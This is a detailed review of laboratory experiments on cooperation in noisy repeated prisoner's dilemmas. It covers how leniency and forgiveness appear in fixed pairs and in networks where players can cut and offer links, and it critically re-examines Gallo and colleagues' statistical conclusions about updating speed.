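Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with noise at a Harvard laboratory to find out which rules people use. Each game continued after every round with a probability of 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. Players had a different partner in every game and played about eight to twelve games each. The computer sometimes changed a player's action, and players learned when this happened to their own action but not when it happened to their partner's.

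Cooperating always cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, so the benefit was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost. The highest benefit produces payoffs of 6, −2, 8 and 0. These are the running payoffs plus 3 points each, which makes no difference in a fixed pair. In these four settings, each action went wrong with a probability of 1/8. Two more groups played with the highest benefit, one with an error rate of 1/16 and the other with no errors.

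Fudenberg and colleagues defined two kinds of patience. Leniency means not punishing a partner's first defection. They measured it as the share of players who cooperated again right after a partner's defection ended a run of mutual cooperation. Forgiveness means cooperating again after punishing. They measured it among players who had cooperated at first, then met a defection, and had defected in the previous round. The table shows behaviour in each player's last four games.

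| Benefit divided by cost | Error rate | Players | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 72 | 54% | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 52 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 64 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 90 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 58 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 48 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

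The article gives two figures for leniency at the lowest benefit, both far below the others. At that benefit, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated much less than in the other settings, where cooperation can be an equilibrium.

An error rate of 1/16 did not reduce cooperation, while a rate of 1/8 reduced it by about 20 percentage points. Players were more lenient with noise than without it. They were somewhat more lenient at 1/16 than at 1/8, a result that Fudenberg and colleagues found surprising and did not explain.

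The researchers estimated which of 20 rules people followed. Some rules came from the theoretical literature and others from the players, many of whom wrote that they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection. The statistical model assumes that each player follows one rule throughout but sometimes departs from it. It calculates how likely each player's choices would be under every rule, then finds the mix of rules that makes all the choices most likely. According to the estimates, people kept to their rule in about 90% of decisions. In simulated games where the researchers knew the rules, the method recovered the right share of players using each one. The games were too short for the method to distinguish very long punishments from permanent ones.

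Lenient rules made up 18% of the mix at the lowest benefit and 60% to 63% at the three higher ones. Constant defection remained common, at 14% to 29%, and there was no sign of win-stay, lose-shift in any of the four settings. Fudenberg and colleagues then calculated how many points per game each rule would earn against the estimated mix of partners.

| Rule | Benefit 1.5 times cost | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
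|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Defect twice after two defections in a row | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |
| Defect forever after two rounds in a row with a defection | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |

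At the lowest benefit, constant defection earned the most of the rules people used, and patience reduced earnings. When the benefit of cooperating was twice its cost, the most successful rule was lenient but never forgave. At the two highest benefits, the most successful rule was both lenient and forgiving.

Leniency itself added little to earnings. Tit-for-two-tats earned only 2% more than tit-for-tat at the highest benefit and about the same at the next highest. Grim trigger earned 19% less than tit-for-two-tats at the highest benefit. Strict players probably did well because so many of their partners were lenient, and two players keep retaliating against each other only if both are strict. If Ann follows tit-for-tat and Ben follows tit-for-two-tats, Ann retaliates once for Ben's mistake, Ben lets it pass, and both cooperate again.

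Players seem to have been lenient more out of calculation than kindness. After the games, they divided money between themselves and a stranger, and those who gave more had not been more lenient. When the benefit of cooperation was highest, 16% of players defected in more than 85% of their rounds. Constant defectors probably persisted because they never learned what cooperation could earn.

### When only the information is wrong

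Noise can also distort what a player learns about the partner's action without changing the action itself. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared three kinds of information in fixed pairs. The details here come from the 2015 working paper of the same title. In the experiment, 206 people at New York University played games that continued after each round with a probability of 0.9. In one condition, players saw their partner's true action. In the other two, they saw a signal of it that was wrong 10% of the time. Both partners saw both signals in one of these conditions, while in the other, the private condition, each player saw only the signal about the other. Average payoffs for each pair of actions were the same in all three conditions.

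Private signals should make cooperation hardest. Suppose Ann is sure that Ben is cooperating and then sees a bad signal. She should conclude that the signal is wrong and ignore it, because defecting would probably send Ben a bad signal. But if Ann ignores bad signals, Ben can defect without being punished. In theory, players can cooperate with private signals only if they choose partly at random, in carefully balanced proportions.

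| | True action | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a defection or bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient rules | 33% | 48% | 51% |

People cooperated as much with private signals as when they saw true actions, so the theoretical difficulty of cooperating with private signals mattered little in practice. The estimated rise in lenient rules is uncertain (p = 0.13 for private signals against true actions), but players' reactions to a first bad signal also show more leniency.

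About a fifth of players with private signals seem to have kept a running total between −2 and 2, adding one for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and to have cooperated unless the total was negative. This works like a crude statistical test. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal version for players who agree to mix their actions in set proportions. Each player sees only the resulting actions, and no single action can prove that a partner broke the agreement, so players punish only when the record of actions fails a test. Under a slightly relaxed definition of equilibrium, patient enough players can then sustain any achievable payoffs that give each at least what she could secure alone.

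Experiments differ on whether noise lowers cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues found that public signals raised it, while Fudenberg and colleagues found that an error rate of 1/8 lowered it. One difference is that noise changed the actions themselves in Fudenberg's experiment, so even partners who meant to cooperate earned less, whereas Aoyagi and colleagues kept average payoffs the same. Evans and Sesmero, in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found less cooperation when payoffs were noisy, apparently because players misjudged what their partners had done and so found it harder to defect only against defectors.

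People tolerate bad outcomes because they doubt their partner meant them. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber tested this in *It's the thought that counts* (2015) by showing players what their partner had intended. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, players who knew the intention mostly ignored the accidental outcome.

Removing doubt about whether a partner defected can also make people harsher. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) reports this from an experiment with 136 students in Konstanz. Signals were public and wrong 20% of the time, and games continued with a probability of 0.8. In one condition, partners received the same signal whenever they had chosen the same action. If their actions differed, the signals were independent and disagreed 68% of the time. Different signals therefore proved that one partner had defected, and a player who had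 cooperated knew it was the other. In the comparison condition, signals were always independent.

In theory, correlated signals allow full cooperation at any delta above 0.54, if players defect forever once the signals disagree. With independent signals the threshold is 0.81, just above the experiment's delta of 0.8. Yet cooperation in the last three games was 78% with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones.

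Players did use the extra information. About 40% seem to have followed the rule of defecting forever after a mismatch. Players who had just cooperated, and then saw a bad signal about their partner and a good one about themselves, cooperated again 79% of the time with independent signals but only 33% with correlated signals. Better detection led to harsher punishment, and the two effects cancelled out. Over the first five rounds, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with correlated signals and by 9 with independent ones. All pairs could chat for two minutes before each game, which may have raised cooperation in both conditions and left less room for correlated signals to help.

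### What leniency costs when nobody can leave

After a long run of cooperation, Ben defects. Either he follows tit-for-tat and the computer changed his action, or he has decided to defect from now on. With the running payoffs, defecting in the next round earns Ann 2 points more than cooperating in both cases. But if the computer changed his action, Ben will copy her defection just as she returns to cooperating. She then loses 8 points if the game lasts that long, which has a 7/8 chance, so she loses 7 on average. Retaliating therefore raises her expected payoff only if the chance that the computer changed Ben's action is below 2/7, or about 29%.

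Ann can only cooperate with Ben or defect against him. If Ben is a real defector, she gets −5 by waiting and −3 by punishing, so she loses 2 points for each round she waits, and continued patience lets him go on exploiting her. She doesn't miss a chance to find someone else, because she can't have another partner. Gallo and colleagues extend leniency and forgiveness to cutting and proposing links, where the same patience would lose Ann more points. She could get 0 by cutting the link, so she would lose 5 points in each round with a real defector, or 8 if a cooperator could take Ben's place.

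## Noise with changeable links, the effect on cooperation

Gallo and colleagues let players leave their partners in a game with noise, and measured how noise affects cooperation when chances to leave are rare and when they are frequent. One of their examples is a criminal who buys stolen credit card numbers that don't work. The seller may have invented the numbers, or the police may have interfered. The buyer can't tell which, but can buy from someone else next time.

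### Slow and fast groups, with and without noise

The players were 384 undergraduates at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They played in 32 groups of 12 for at least 25 rounds, with the payoffs of the running example (3, −5, 5 and −3). Eight groups played under each combination of slow or fast updating, with or without noise.

In the first round, all 66 pairs in a group had a link. Every later round had three steps:

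1. The computer drew 6 pairs at random in slow groups and 33 in fast groups. In a linked pair, either player could cut the link. In an unlinked pair, either could propose one.
2. If only one of the two had proposed a link, the other accepted or refused. If both had, the link formed at once.
3. Each player chose one action for all her partners.

Players saw the others' last five actions when deciding about links. In half of the groups, the computer reversed each player's action with a probability of 15%, and everyone knew this. Players learned when their own actions had been reversed, but for others they saw only the resulting actions.

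A reversed action affects all of a player's partners, because she has only one action per round. The computer reversed an average of 1.8 actions per round in a group of 12. Even if all 12 players meant to cooperate, they would all do so in only 14% of rounds.

The main analysis covers rounds 2 to 21, because cooperation dropped steeply near the end. Including rounds 22 to 25 did not change the results. Gallo and colleagues counted a pair as cooperating if they were linked and both meant to cooperate, so reversed actions do not lower the count directly.

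### What noise does to the value of a link

Suppose Ann and Ben have a link and both mean to cooperate. The computer carries out each action correctly with probability 0.85, which gives four possible outcomes.

| What happens | Probability | Ann's points |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.7225 | 3 |
| Ann cooperates, Ben defects | 0.1275 | −5 |
| Ann defects, Ben cooperates | 0.1275 | 5 |
| Both defect | 0.0225 | −3 |

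Ann's points, weighted by their probabilities, average 2.10 per round. The same calculation gives the following values for the other combinations of intentions.

| What the players mean to do | Ann's points without noise | Ann's average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2.10 |
| Ann cooperates, Ben defects | −5 | −3.50 |
| Ann defects, Ben cooperates | 5 | 3.50 |
| Both defect | −3 | −2.10 |

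Noise reduces the value of every link to 70% of what it was, so a link with someone who intends to cooperate is still better than no link, and a link with someone who intends to defect is still worse. With or without noise, a cooperator is better off with no partners if more than 37.5% of their partners intend to defect.

This even shrinkage depends on the payoffs being symmetric around zero. With Rand and colleagues' payoffs (50, −50, 100 and 0), the same noise would raise the share of defectors a cooperator can tolerate from 50% to 61%. It would then be hard to separate the effect of noise on how many bad partners players can tolerate from its effect on what players know.

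In the game with symmetric payoffs, noise mainly makes it harder to judge players. A player who always means to cooperate has five cooperative actions on her record only 44% of the time. The rest of the time, she looks like someone who occasionally defects.

### How much cooperation noise cost

Noise lowered cooperation at both speeds.

| | Slow, no noise | Slow, noise | Fast, no noise | Fast, noise |
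|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs linked and meaning to cooperate | 0.255 | 0.144 | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| Group's total points per round | 56 | −20 | 96 | 21 |
| Share of players meaning to cooperate (approximate) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Average number of partners | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 |

The fall in the share of cooperating pairs was statistically significant in both slow groups (p = 0.003) and fast groups (p = 0.024), as was the fall in total points (p = 0.017 and p = 0.028, respectively). In the first round, an average of 6.6 to 6.9 of the 12 players chose to cooperate, with no significant difference between the four kinds of group, so the later differences arose during the game.

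The shares of players in the third row are weighted averages of the rates that Gallo and colleagues report separately for people who cooperated in the first round and people who defected in it. In slow groups without noise, for example, an average of 6.625 of the 12 players cooperated in the first round, and they meant to cooperate 69.1% of the time. The other 5.375 meant to cooperate 48.2% of the time. The combined share is (6.625 × 0.691 + 5.375 × 0.482)/12 ≈ 0.60.

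Most of the lost points came from changes in players' behaviour rather than directly from reversed actions. If players had kept the same links and intentions, noise would have cut total points by 30%, from 56 to 39 in slow groups and from 96 to 67 in fast ones. The actual totals were about 60 and 46 points below these figures. Slow groups with noise would have done better with no links, since an empty network earns zero.

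Noise reduced cooperation because fewer players intended to cooperate with the partners they had. The average number of partners fell slightly in slow groups and rose slightly in fast ones, but neither change was significant.

Noise reduced cooperation somewhat less in the fast groups. The share of cooperating pairs fell by 0.087 in fast groups and 0.111 in slow groups, and the share of players who meant to cooperate fell by 12 and 16 percentage points. The loss in total points was nearly the same, 75 in fast groups and 77 in slow groups. Gallo and colleagues did not report a test of whether the loss differed between speeds.

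The article labels its figures for the spread of the results as standard errors, but they fit its p-values only if they are standard deviations between groups. The difference between the two losses of cooperating pairs is 0.024, and on that reading its standard error is about 0.05, so it could easily be due to chance. With eight groups per combination, the difference would have to be about 0.14 for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than the whole loss in slow groups. Even if fast updating had prevented the loss completely, the experiment would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting the effect.

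### Why speed made so little difference

Fast updating raised the share of cooperating pairs by 0.03 without noise (p = 0.345) and by 0.054 with noise (p = 0.071). Total points were about 40 higher in fast groups, both with noise (p = 0.132) and without it (p = 0.182). None of these differences was significant. Gallo and colleagues conclude that speed matters far less than noise. They could not reproduce the strong effect of speed in the experiments by Rand's and Wang's groups.

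Gallo and colleagues' results do not rule out a moderate effect. By the same rough method, the true effect of speed without noise could be anywhere from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.11. For them to be fairly sure of detecting a gain, it would have had to be about 0.11, the same size as the loss noise caused in the slow groups. All the differences are in the same direction, as a modest benefit of speed would produce.

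These results also conflict less with Wang's experiment than they seem to. In Wang's experiment, the gains in cooperation had nearly levelled off at one link change per player per round, which is at most about 9% of pairs, the same share as in the slow groups here. Both the slow and fast rates here may therefore be in the range where more frequent changes add little. This experiment had no groups whose links never changed, so it can't show how much the slow rate itself raised cooperation.

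The payoffs could have either increased or reduced the effect of more frequent partner choice. Cooperating gave a partner four times what it cost, compared with twice in the experiments of Rand's and Shirado's groups. A higher return could support cooperation even when choice is infrequent, leaving less room for frequent choice to increase it. But a defecting partner also cost a cooperator more, relative to what a cooperating partner gave her, so being able to leave quickly should have been more valuable.

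Starting with all players linked probably mattered too. With seven cooperators and five defectors, a cooperator loses 7 points in the first round and a defector earns 23. A cooperator in a slow group then gets to decide about one of her five defecting partners roughly every second round, compared with two or three per round in a fast group. This should have favoured the fast groups. But since players already had every possible partner, nobody could cooperate to gain new ones. In the earlier calculation for the experiment of Rand's group, four fifths of what a player lost by defecting once came from links the player failed to gain.

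The calculation gives a different result for this game. Suppose a player with 11 partners defects once and then returns to cooperation, while everyone else cooperates. When the others can change links, they cut their link with anyone who defected in the last round. They restore it at the next chance after that player has cooperated again.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained by defecting once | 22 | 22 |
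| Links lost before the next round | 1 | 5.5 |
| Average rounds until a lost link returns | 11 | 2 |
| Total cost at 3 points per link and round | 33 | 33 |

Slow updating delays both the loss of links and their return, so in a long game a single defection has the same total cost at both speeds. If the others held it against the defector for all five rounds in which they could see it, the cost would be five times as high but would still not depend on speed. In slow groups, the cost builds up over many rounds, so defecting once is profitable when fewer than 12 rounds remain, whereas in fast groups it is profitable only in the last round or two.

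By this calculation, updating speed should matter mostly in the second half of the game. In the Rand group's experiment, games lasted only five rounds on average, so a slow penalty often came too late or not at all. The calculation leaves out permanent defectors, who do gain from slow updating because they keep their partners longer.

The effect is small partly because of how cooperation was measured. Players in fast groups without noise had fewer partners, so the gain looks smaller when measured across pairs than across players. But Gallo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with either measure.

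### The missing comparison with fixed links

The experiment cannot show whether changeable links soften the effect of noise, because every group had them. They could plausibly do so, since players can look for better partners instead of starting feuds. A test would also need groups with fixed links, both with and without noise, to compare how much cooperation each kind of group loses when noise is added.

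In a roughly comparable experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, an error rate of 1/8 lowered cooperation by 19 percentage points in fixed pairs with the same ratio of benefit to cost. The drops of 16 and 12 points in Singapore were smaller, although the error rate was slightly higher. But the experiments differed in the number of partners, the length of the games and the level of cooperation without noise, so the smaller drops are weak evidence that partner choice helped.

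The result would also depend on which fixed groups are used for comparison. If 12 players were all linked to each other in a fixed network, cooperation would probably collapse even without noise, because the rule for fixed networks allows cooperation with at most three neighbours at these payoffs. Noise would then have little cooperation left to reduce, and cooperation with changeable links could look more fragile only because it started higher. Fixed pairs would be a more demanding comparison.

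Two experiments with pairs have compared staying with leaving when players cannot be sure what their partner did. In *At-Will Relationships* (Wilson and Wu, 2016), pairs of students in Pittsburgh worked on joint projects. Each partner decided whether to make an effort, which cost $1. The project succeeded 98% of the time if both did, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. Partners saw only whether it had succeeded. In some sessions, either partner could end the partnership for good, and both then received a fixed payment for each remaining round.

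Students who could not leave their partners cooperated in 42% of the first five rounds. When students could leave for a payment of less than $1, the least a defector could earn in a round, cooperation rose to between 54% and 71%. Partners then hardly ever parted, so the option to leave raised cooperation mainly as a threat. When the payment was higher, more pairs broke up, and cooperation was only 41% to 47%, counting the rounds after a breakup as rounds without cooperation.

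When whoever ended the partnership received the larger payment, most students left at the first opportunity. Cooperation was very high when a neutral judge instead gave the larger payment to the more cooperative partner. Such a judge partly offsets the damage from noise, because a cooperator who leaves no longer needs to prove who was at fault.

*Better stuck together or free to go?* (Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener, 2017) reports results less favourable to leaving. In Jena, 316 people chose in each round between a joint project and working alone. Success depended partly on luck, and neither partner saw how hard the other had worked. Pairs who could not leave earned an average of 7.9 points per round. The average was the same when people could leave but earned nothing by working alone, and 7.1 to 7.4 when they earned something by working alone.

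Joint projects that continued did no better when leaving was easy. People left too often because they overestimated, by 20 to 29 percentage points, how likely their partner was to leave. Many left even though they believed their partner was working hard enough to make staying worthwhile if both stayed.

In both experiments, an attractive alternative broke up pairs who would have done better together. Their results differ on whether the threat of leaving makes people cooperate more. Neither had a condition without noise, so they can't show whether the option to leave reduces the losses from noise. In both, leaving meant being alone. In a network, a player who cuts a link can propose a new one to someone with a better record, which should make leaving more useful, although noise makes the records less reliable.

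### Noise in a market

The closest later experiment with noise and free choice of partners is a market game in *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026), which studied how police could disrupt illegal online markets. The 392 participants, recruited online, played in groups of three sellers and four buyers for 20 rounds. Sellers could advertise better goods than they had produced. Buyers chose a seller, saw what they had received and gave a rating. Later buyers could see the seller's average rating and last three ratings.

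In some markets, 20% of purchases never arrived, and buyers did not know whether the seller had cheated them. In others, the computer replaced 20% of the ratings with random ones. Some markets had both kinds of noise and some had neither. The researchers compared the markets' efficiency in the last ten rounds, measured as the share of possible gains from trade that players achieved.

Failed deliveries lowered efficiency by 70%, and by 76% in markets that also had false ratings. The loss remained significant after accounting for the missing goods, because buyers also bought less. False ratings alone had no effect. The researchers suggest that buyers could do without ratings because they returned to sellers they had already dealt with.

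The market game separates two effects that occur together in the Singapore experiment, where a reversed action changes both the partner's points and the player's record. If its result carries over to a prisoner's dilemma with links, noise harms cooperation mainly through what players experience themselves, and less through errors in strangers' records. The result may not carry over, because buyers and sellers have different roles and a buyer does not need the seller's consent to trade. The market game also had no condition in which buyers had to keep the same seller.

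Failed deliveries also helped the biggest seller, whose share of sales was 59%, compared with 41% without noise. A seller with one sale in a round loses it 20% of the time, but a seller with two loses both only 4% of the time, so larger sellers usually had at least one satisfied buyer. Players in the Singapore experiment had no such protection, because a single reversed action reached all their partners.

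## Noise with changeable links, how players punished

Noise lowered cooperation in Singapore mainly because fewer players meant to cooperate, and Gallo and colleagues looked at how players punished one another to find out why. They applied two terms from the work on fixed pairs to links. Leniency means keeping a link with a partner who has a poor record, and forgiveness means offering a link to a player who has one. Records cover the last five rounds and are based on actions as the computer carried them out. A poor record has at most one cooperative action, a mixed record has two or three, and a good record has four or five.

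### What five noisy actions reveal

How patient a player should be depends on how well a partner's record separates unlucky cooperators from real defectors. Suppose some players always mean to cooperate, the others always mean to defect, and the computer reverses 15% of actions. The table gives the chance of each record.

| Cooperative actions out of five | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
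|---|---|---|
| None or one (poor) | 0.2% | 83.5% |
| Two (mixed) | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Three (mixed) | 13.8% | 2.4% |
| Four or five (good) | 83.5% | 0.2% |

A poor record is about 375 times as likely to come from a defector as from a cooperator. Both types produce a mixed record 16% of the time, so the category alone doesn't distinguish them, but the number of cooperative actions helps. A mixed record with two cooperative actions is almost six times as likely to come from a defector as from a cooperator, and with three the odds are reversed.

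Players who judge by a single action do much worse. Suppose Ann and Ben always mean to cooperate, but each cuts the link at a review if the other's last action was a defection. The computer reverses at least one of their actions in 28% of rounds. Their pair is reviewed every 2 rounds on average in fast groups and every 11 in slow ones, so their link lasts only about 7 rounds in fast groups and 40 in slow ones. If they link again at the first review where both players' last actions were cooperative, the link returns after about 3 rounds in fast groups and 15 in slow ones. They are therefore linked 72% of the time at either speed.

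The rows below compare other rules in the same way. They assume that cooperators keep or offer a link only if the other player passes the test, and that defectors want every link they can get.

| Test for a link | Share of time two cooperators are linked | Share of time a cooperator and a defector are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the last round | 72% | 15% |
| Cooperated in all of the last five | 20% | under 0.1% |
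| Cooperated in at least three of the last five | 95% | 3% |
| Cooperated in at least two of the last five | 99.6% | 16% |

A simple majority test would have kept cooperators together and defectors out almost as well as perfect information. The updating rate changes how soon a group reaches these shares but not their size.

Real players were less consistent. With noise, people who cooperated in the first round later chose cooperation 54% of the time in slow groups and 67% in fast ones, while first-round defectors chose it 30% and 42% of the time. Someone who intends to cooperate in half of all rounds has a poor record 19% of the time. A player with a poor record can therefore be wavering or retaliating, and might return to cooperation.

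### More patience with poor records

Players treated others with good records much the same with and without noise. They cut links to partners with good records about 2% of the times they could, and offered links to candidates with good records about 90% of the time. Noise made players more patient with those who had poor or mixed records. Gallo and colleagues estimated this effect separately for each speed, controlling for the player's own last action, position in the network and personal characteristics. The estimates are changes in log-odds, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the fast estimate minus the slow one, with a standard error calculated from the other two.

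| Effect of noise on | Slow groups | Fast groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a partner with a poor record | −0.397 (0.394) | −0.949 (0.375) | −0.55 (0.54) |
| Cutting a partner with a mixed record | −0.372 (0.323) | −0.820 (0.207) | −0.45 (0.38) |
| Offering a link to someone with a poor record | 1.684 (1.760) | 0.789 (0.393) | −0.90 (1.80) |
| Offering a link to someone with a mixed record | 0.145 (0.341) | 0.763 (0.205) | 0.62 (0.40) |

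All four effects are statistically significant in fast groups, and none is in slow groups. In fast groups, noise cut the odds of dropping a partner with a poor record by about 60% (estimate −0.949) and roughly doubled the odds of offering such a person a link (estimate 0.789).

Players who had just cooperated cut most of the links to partners with poor records. In slow groups, their odds of cutting such a link were about four times those of players who had just defected, and in fast groups about 1.4 times. This fits the payoffs, because a defecting partner lowers a cooperator's payoff more than a defector's.

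In fast groups, players were also quicker to drop a partner when they had only accepted that partner's offer than when they had proposed the link themselves.

### Whether speed changed the effect of noise

Gallo and colleagues conclude that noise affected cutting and offering differently at the two speeds, because its effects were significant only in fast groups. This does not follow. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, says that researchers in applied fields often compare a significant effect with a non-significant one and explain the difference without testing it. A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives an example with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. The first looks like no effect and the second like strong evidence, but the two estimates are only about one and a half standard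 errors apart, and even less once the uncertainty in both is counted.

The estimates for cutting links to players with poor records resemble that example. The estimated effect of noise is 2.5 standard errors from zero in fast groups and 1.0 in slow groups, but the difference between the two is only about one standard error. A gap that large would arise by chance in nearly a third of such experiments even if noise had the same effect at both speeds. For players with mixed records, the gap is 1.2 standard errors for cutting links and 1.6 for offering them. For offers to players with poor records, the estimate is larger in slow groups, but it is so imprecise that we can learn almost nothing from it.

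Three of the four gaps are in the direction the researchers expected, so frequent updating may have strengthened the effect of noise, but the data are also compatible with no difference. If noise had the same effect on cutting links to partners with poor records at both speeds, the best estimate of that effect is the precision-weighted average of the two estimates, −0.69 (standard error 0.27). Noise would then have halved the odds of cutting these links in both slow and fast groups.

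There is also less evidence from slow groups because their players had fewer decisions to make. The estimates for mixed records are based on 3,735 cutting decisions in fast groups and 754 in slow ones.

Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2020) interpreted the same data differently in an earlier draft, *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World*. In that draft, the effect of noise on offers to people with poor records was significant in slow groups too (1.929, standard error 0.891), and they concluded that noise made players more forgiving at either speed. They also reported that players in slow groups dropped partners who defected but gave strangers a second chance. The published article has a similar estimate, 1.684, but its standard error is twice as large, and the article no longer reports this difference between partners and strangers.

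The main change was in how uncertainty was calculated. The draft treated each player's decisions as a separate cluster of related data, while the article treated each group of 12 as one cluster. The article's method is better because players in a group respond to one another. But it leaves only 16 clusters at each speed, which is few for reliable standard errors, so whether a result falls just above or just below the 5% significance threshold deserves little weight.

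### What patience costs at each speed

Gallo and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower risk of being patient when players can cut links often. In a slow group, a player who gives a real defector the benefit of the doubt may be stuck with him for a long time. But a player who wrongly cuts a cooperator also has to wait longer to repair the mistake.

Suppose Ann intends to cooperate and has a chance to cut her link with Ben, who has either started defecting or had a cooperative move changed by noise. With noise, she loses an average of 3.5 points a round with a defector and gains an average of 2.1 with a cooperator. The table shows how many points worse off each mistake leaves her by the time the pair comes up again.

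| Ann's mistake | Fast (2 rounds) | Slow (11 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a defector | 7 | 38.5 |
| Cutting a cooperator | 4.2 | 23.1 |

Both mistakes reduce Ann's payoff 5.5 times as much in the slow group, so the same rule applies at both speeds. If *q* is the probability that Ben is a defector, Ann should cut the link when 3.5*q* is greater than 2.1(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 37.5%. This holds with or without noise. Ann does not need to keep the link to learn more about Ben, because she can see his record without it as long as he has other partners.

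If every player were either a constant cooperator or a constant defector, this rule would almost always justify cutting a partner with a poor record. Ann should keep Ben only if fewer than about one player in 600 were a defector. If half of all players were defectors, she should cut a partner with two cooperative actions out of five, who would have an 85% chance of being a defector, and keep one with three, who would have a 15% chance.

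The calculation assumes that Ann can restore the link at the next chance. If Ben might refuse, cutting becomes the riskier choice, and speed starts to matter. If 15 rounds remain and Ann will know by the next chance what kind of player Ben is, she should cut only if the probability that he is a defector is above these values.

| Chance that an attempt to restore the link succeeds | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
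| 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 44% | 54% |
| 0% | 52% | 82% |

If a cut were final, a player in a fast group would have good reason to wait. She would lose little by cutting two rounds later, but a cooperator she wrongly dropped would be gone for the rest of the game. In a slow group, waiting also uses up much of the game. The researchers' explanation therefore works if cut links are hard to restore.

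Dropped links were probably not hard to restore in this experiment. Players offered links to people with good records at about 90% of their chances, and a constant cooperator has a good record 84% of the time. Two players with good records would both make an offer about 81% of the time, which would form the link at once. When only one made an offer, the other accepted less than half the time. These figures suggest that an attempt to restore a link would succeed about 85% of the time, which puts the thresholds at 39% in slow groups and 41% in fast ones. But people may be less willing to take back someone who dropped them, and the published figures do not show how often they refused.

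A dislike of losses would not create a difference between speeds either. If Ann minds losing a point twice as much as she enjoys gaining one, she should cut her link to Ben once the probability that he is a defector passes 16%, at either speed. Speed would matter if she especially feared one long run of losses, but little money was at stake. Each player's pay depended on six random rounds and two random group members in each, so being stuck with a defector for 11 rounds cost about one Singapore dollar on average, compared with 20 cents for two rounds. Players may still have reacted to the points on their screens.

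The explanation also implies that players should be more forgiving in fast groups, because a player who links to a defector there can soon drop the link. Players were more lenient in fast groups, with and without noise, but not more forgiving. Three of the four estimates show slightly less forgiveness in fast groups, and none is significant.

Inaction would produce this pattern. Players made an average of 5.5 link decisions a round in fast groups and one in slow groups, and they had to tick a box for every link they wanted to cut or offer. Anyone who left the boxes unticked kept their old partners and gained no new ones. The partners who remained also differed between fast and slow groups. Over any five rounds, a pair had a 97% chance of coming up for review at least once in fast groups, but only a 38% chance in slow ones. A partner with a poor record in a fast group had therefore usually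 survived an earlier review, often by someone inclined to keep them.

### Retaliation by defecting

A player who defects to punish one partner also hurts the others. Gallo and colleagues measured this kind of punishment among players who had just chosen to cooperate. They estimated how much the odds of defecting next rose with the share of a player's partners who had defected. The table compares a player whose partners had all cooperated with one who had seen half of their partners defect.

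| | Slow, no noise | Slow, noise | Fast, no noise | Fast, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor by which the odds of defecting rise | 10 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |

Noise roughly halved the reaction at both speeds, and here the estimated effects are almost identical (−1.53 in slow groups and −1.69 in fast ones). A weaker reaction makes sense, because even a partner who always means to cooperate appears to defect in 15% of rounds.

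With noise, players' choices depended less on how many of their partners had defected. They were more likely to defect than players without noise when few partners had defected, and less likely when many had. The estimated effect of noise was zero when 48% of partners defected in fast groups and 66% in slow ones. This may explain a contradiction in the draft, where the introduction reports that retaliation increased with noise in fast groups and the results report that it decreased.

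In the draft, Gallo and colleagues also concluded that noise did not affect retaliation in slow groups. They reasoned that players there had few chances to cut links, so they had to keep defecting as punishment even when records were unreliable. This conclusion was based on an estimate of −1.46, with a standard error of 0.776. In the article, the estimate is −1.527, with a standard error of 0.762, which makes it just significant. Although the data had hardly changed, the article changes the explanation and concludes that noise weakened retaliation at both speeds.

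Frequent updating also weakened retaliation, clearly with noise (p < 0.05) and less clearly without it (p < 0.10). The researchers see this as a trade-off, in which players who can often cut links use that more precise punishment and defect less. This is plausible, but players in fast groups were no more likely to cut a link at any given chance. Without noise, their odds of dropping a partner with a poor record were about a third of those in slow groups, though they had far more chances to do so. If players in slow groups cut such partners at half of their chances, a partner would face about a 5% risk of being dropped by a given player each round, compared with about 13% in fast groups. Any shift from defecting to cutting must therefore have come from the number of chances.

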